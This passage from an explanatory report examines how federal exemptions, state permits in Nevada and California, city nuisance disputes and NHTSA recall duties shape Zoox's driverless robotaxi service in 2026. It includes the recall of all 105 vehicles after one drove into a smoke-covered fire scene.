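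An easier way for a state to keep these vehicles out is to require a licensed human driver in every commercial robotaxi, which is a rule about operation. Nobody could drive a Zoox vehicle from inside because it has no steering wheel. The same law would also stop Waymo's driverless cars, so the state would lose much more than Zoox's service. If the state applied the law only to vehicles without a steering wheel, a court might well treat it as a vehicle standard.

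The Transportation Department seems to accept that states have this power. Fischer reported that Secretary Duffy's July 2026 letter asking Congress to lift deployment caps also requested a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". The department would probably not need that authority if it could already override state rules on operation.

State law also still largely governs injury lawsuits. Under section 30103(e), complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law. A passenger hurt in a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas could therefore sue, whatever NHTSA concluded about the vehicle's overall safety. Zoox might still rely on Geier if the passenger argued that the vehicle should have had a brake pedal.

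### Nevada and the start of paid rides

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees autonomous vehicles on the state's roads, and the Nevada Transportation Authority regulates companies that carry passengers for pay. Under chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a company that charges for driverless rides needs a permit from the authority to operate as an "autonomous vehicle network company".

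By July 2026, Zoox had permission to give the public free rides. In its 2025 request for a demonstration exemption, Zoox said it was transporting members of the public "in accordance with our state permits". On 30 July, the company was still working to meet the further requirements for paid rides.

On 5 August, Zoox announced that it would start charging fares in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), and paid service began that week. Nevada had therefore approved the fares either before the federal announcement or within eleven days of it. The state probably did most of its review while Zoox was waiting for NHTSA.

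Zoox calculates its fares from a base charge plus time and distance on the best route. Riders see the full price before they book and pay no more if the vehicle takes a longer route. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) compared the prices to the "comfort" tier of other ride-hailing companies, which typically costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride. Zoox did not publish its rates.

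Before the launch, Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried a million riders, Claims Journal reported. That is little more than 1 percent of the distance they would need to drive to show a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026) reported on 3 September that riders could book trips between Harry Reid International Airport and the Strip, Zoox's first airport service. Clark County owns the airport, so Zoox presumably also needed the county's agreement.

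### California's two deployment permits

California also divides authority between two agencies, but each issues separate permits for trials and for commercial service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test vehicles with a safety driver, test them without one, or deploy them. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. Under the program the commission set up in 2020, a company with only a pilot permit cannot charge passengers.

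To charge for driverless rides in California, Zoox needs deployment permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. It had neither on 30 July, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). It was offering free driverless rides in San Francisco, which a company can do with a driverless testing permit from the DMV and a pilot permit from the commission.

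| | Nevada | California |
|---|---|---|
| Agency for vehicles on the road | Department of Motor Vehicles | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Agency for passenger service | Nevada Transportation Authority | Public Utilities Commission |
| Needed for paid driverless rides | An autonomous vehicle network company permit | A driverless deployment permit from each agency |
| Zoox's service in July 2026 | Free rides in Las Vegas | Free rides in San Francisco |
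| Zoox's service in late November 2026 | Paid rides in Las Vegas | Early rider program in San Francisco; employees, family and friends in Santa Monica |

The federal exemption removes one obstacle to deployment in California, because the state's DMV accepts an exemption in place of full compliance with federal standards. But an applicant must also define the roads and conditions in which its ADS will operate, certify that the vehicle can obey traffic law there, and supply a plan for dealing with police and firefighters. California can therefore consider some of the driving issues that the unions and safety groups wanted NHTSA to include in its equivalence finding.

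That could change if NHTSA issues its planned standards for automated driving. The preemption clause has little effect on state requirements for how an ADS drives while no federal standard covers the subject. Once a federal standard does, any state standard for the same aspect of performance would have to be identical. California could still license companies but might lose some freedom to decide how well their vehicles must drive.

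By late November, Zoox still did not appear to have the deployment permits, and it is unclear whether it had applied for either. On 25 November, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) described the Las Vegas service as "now-paid" and San Francisco as an early rider program. In August, the company had declined to give a date for paid rides in any other city.

Zoox has expanded its unpaid operations in California. Its robotaxis began driving in Santa Monica in November, carrying only employees and their families and friends. The company plans to open a Los Angeles waitlist in 2027, before it admits early riders.

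Waymo took thirteen months to open fully in Los Angeles. It launched its service there in October 2023, received state approval for paid driverless rides in March 2024 and opened to everyone in the service area that November, Hall reported. If Zoox took as long from its first public rides, it would not open fully in Los Angeles before 2028, the year its federal exemption is due to end.

### What states and cities can do after approval

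States can also restrict a service they have already approved. In October 2023 California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, three weeks after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo from its freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). InsideEVs reported that Waymo then took its robotaxis off highways nationwide.

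The federal exemption would not protect Zoox from a similar ban. NHTSA could authorize it to use faster roads, and California could still refuse.

In California, state agencies license robotaxis, so cities have less power, but they can still regulate the land that the companies use. Santa Monica residents complained about beeping, glare and queues at two Waymo charging lots, and in November 2025 the city council voted 6-0 to declare the overnight operations there a public nuisance. Waymo and the city sued each other. A judge barred overnight operations on 27 July 2026, but an appeals court stayed the order in September. Zoox will also need somewhere to charge its vehicles, and a federal exemption or state permit will not settle disputes with neighbors.

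### The recall of all 105 robotaxis

At the federal level, NHTSA can still test the vehicle against every requirement it did not waive, and investigate if it doubts Zoox's certification.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge, even if the vehicle meets every federal safety standard. This duty also covers defects in how an automated driving system drives.

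Zoox went through this process a few weeks before it received the exemption. On 20 June, one of its empty robotaxis entered a smoke-covered fire scene in Las Vegas that firefighters had not yet marked off with cones. After the vehicle stopped, a Zoox remote assistant guided it as it reversed out. Firefighters then put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox reported the event to NHTSA on 25 June, as the demonstration exemption required. On 7 July, its safety committee decided to recall the ADS software on all 105 robotaxis, and the company notified the agency the next day. As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its procedures for keeping vehicles away from fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, it released software that improved how the vehicles detect and respond to heavy smoke.

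In its recall report to NHTSA, Zoox described this as the only such event it had experienced. The published version leaves the cause field blank, although Zoox had spent more than two weeks investigating. Outsiders therefore know that the old software could miss heavy smoke but not why, so they can't easily judge whether the new software fixes the whole problem or only situations close to what happened in Las Vegas.

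In its acknowledgment of the recall, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), NHTSA reminded Zoox that once a manufacturer has reported a defect, it may not sell a vehicle or piece of equipment with that defect, or introduce it into interstate commerce, until it has fixed the problem. Zoox therefore could not have added robotaxis running the old software, even with an exemption. Zoox must also file eight quarterly reports, followed by three annual ones.

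Those reports make more sense for an ordinary recall, where owners may take months to bring their cars in. Zoox had no owners or dealers to notify, and it had updated every vehicle in use on public roads before NHTSA sent the acknowledgment on 16 July. For a company like Zoox, a recall mainly creates a public record of the failure and a legal duty to correct it.

Zoox had issued a software recall before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers 332 vehicles that could cross lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. That number was larger because it included converted test cars with human drivers as well as robotaxis. By 19 December 2025, Zoox had updated all the vehicles it was using on public roads.

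### NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes

On 8 July, the day Zoox gave notice of the recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency responders (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison told the companies to focus on the problem immediately and said NHTSA would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

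Some coverage made the recall look like a response to this letter. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* described it as coming "directly after" Morrison's demand. Zoox says its committee had decided on the recall a day earlier. But the company had been discussing the fire with NHTSA since late June, so agency pressure may have influenced the decision.

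Fischer notes that the letter is a call to action, not a binding rule. It names no company and sets no performance standard. Its most important legal point may be Morrison's description of the failures as a "functional insufficiency" rather than rare "edge cases". NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect without first writing a standard. After this warning, a company will find it harder to dismiss such a failure as a rare event.

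Morrison also pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and jail. Those penalties come mostly from state law, which has had to adapt to cars that have no driver to ticket. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when its driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule.

Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would turn some of NHTSA's expectations into law. Companies would have to run a 24-hour hotline and answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Officials could order vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. Companies would also have to give emergency agencies a response guide and a rescue sheet, both of which Zoox already submitted with its exemption application. NHTSA would have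 two years to issue minimum performance standards for how the vehicles support emergency work.

The order to avoid an area could have helped in Las Vegas only if someone had sent it before the robotaxi arrived. The firefighters had not yet set out cones and may not have had time to notify a robotaxi company either, so the ADS still has to recognize smoke by itself.

### Recalls and investigations since the exemption

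The smoke recall was still Zoox's most recent on 5 August, when Reuters reported on the company's plans for paid service. Zoox does not appear to have issued another recall by the end of November. NHTSA could still have opened an investigation, since it can do so long before a recall, and an investigation may not lead to one. Its earlier investigation of Zoox's certification lasted more than two years.

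Waymo has had more trouble over the same months. Sinkewicz reported that it issued two recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic by hand. A Waymo vehicle had also struck a nine-year-old near a Santa Monica school in January, which caused minor injuries and led to federal investigations. Waymo's fleet is far larger than Zoox's, so the number of recalls alone is weak evidence of which company's vehicles drive better.
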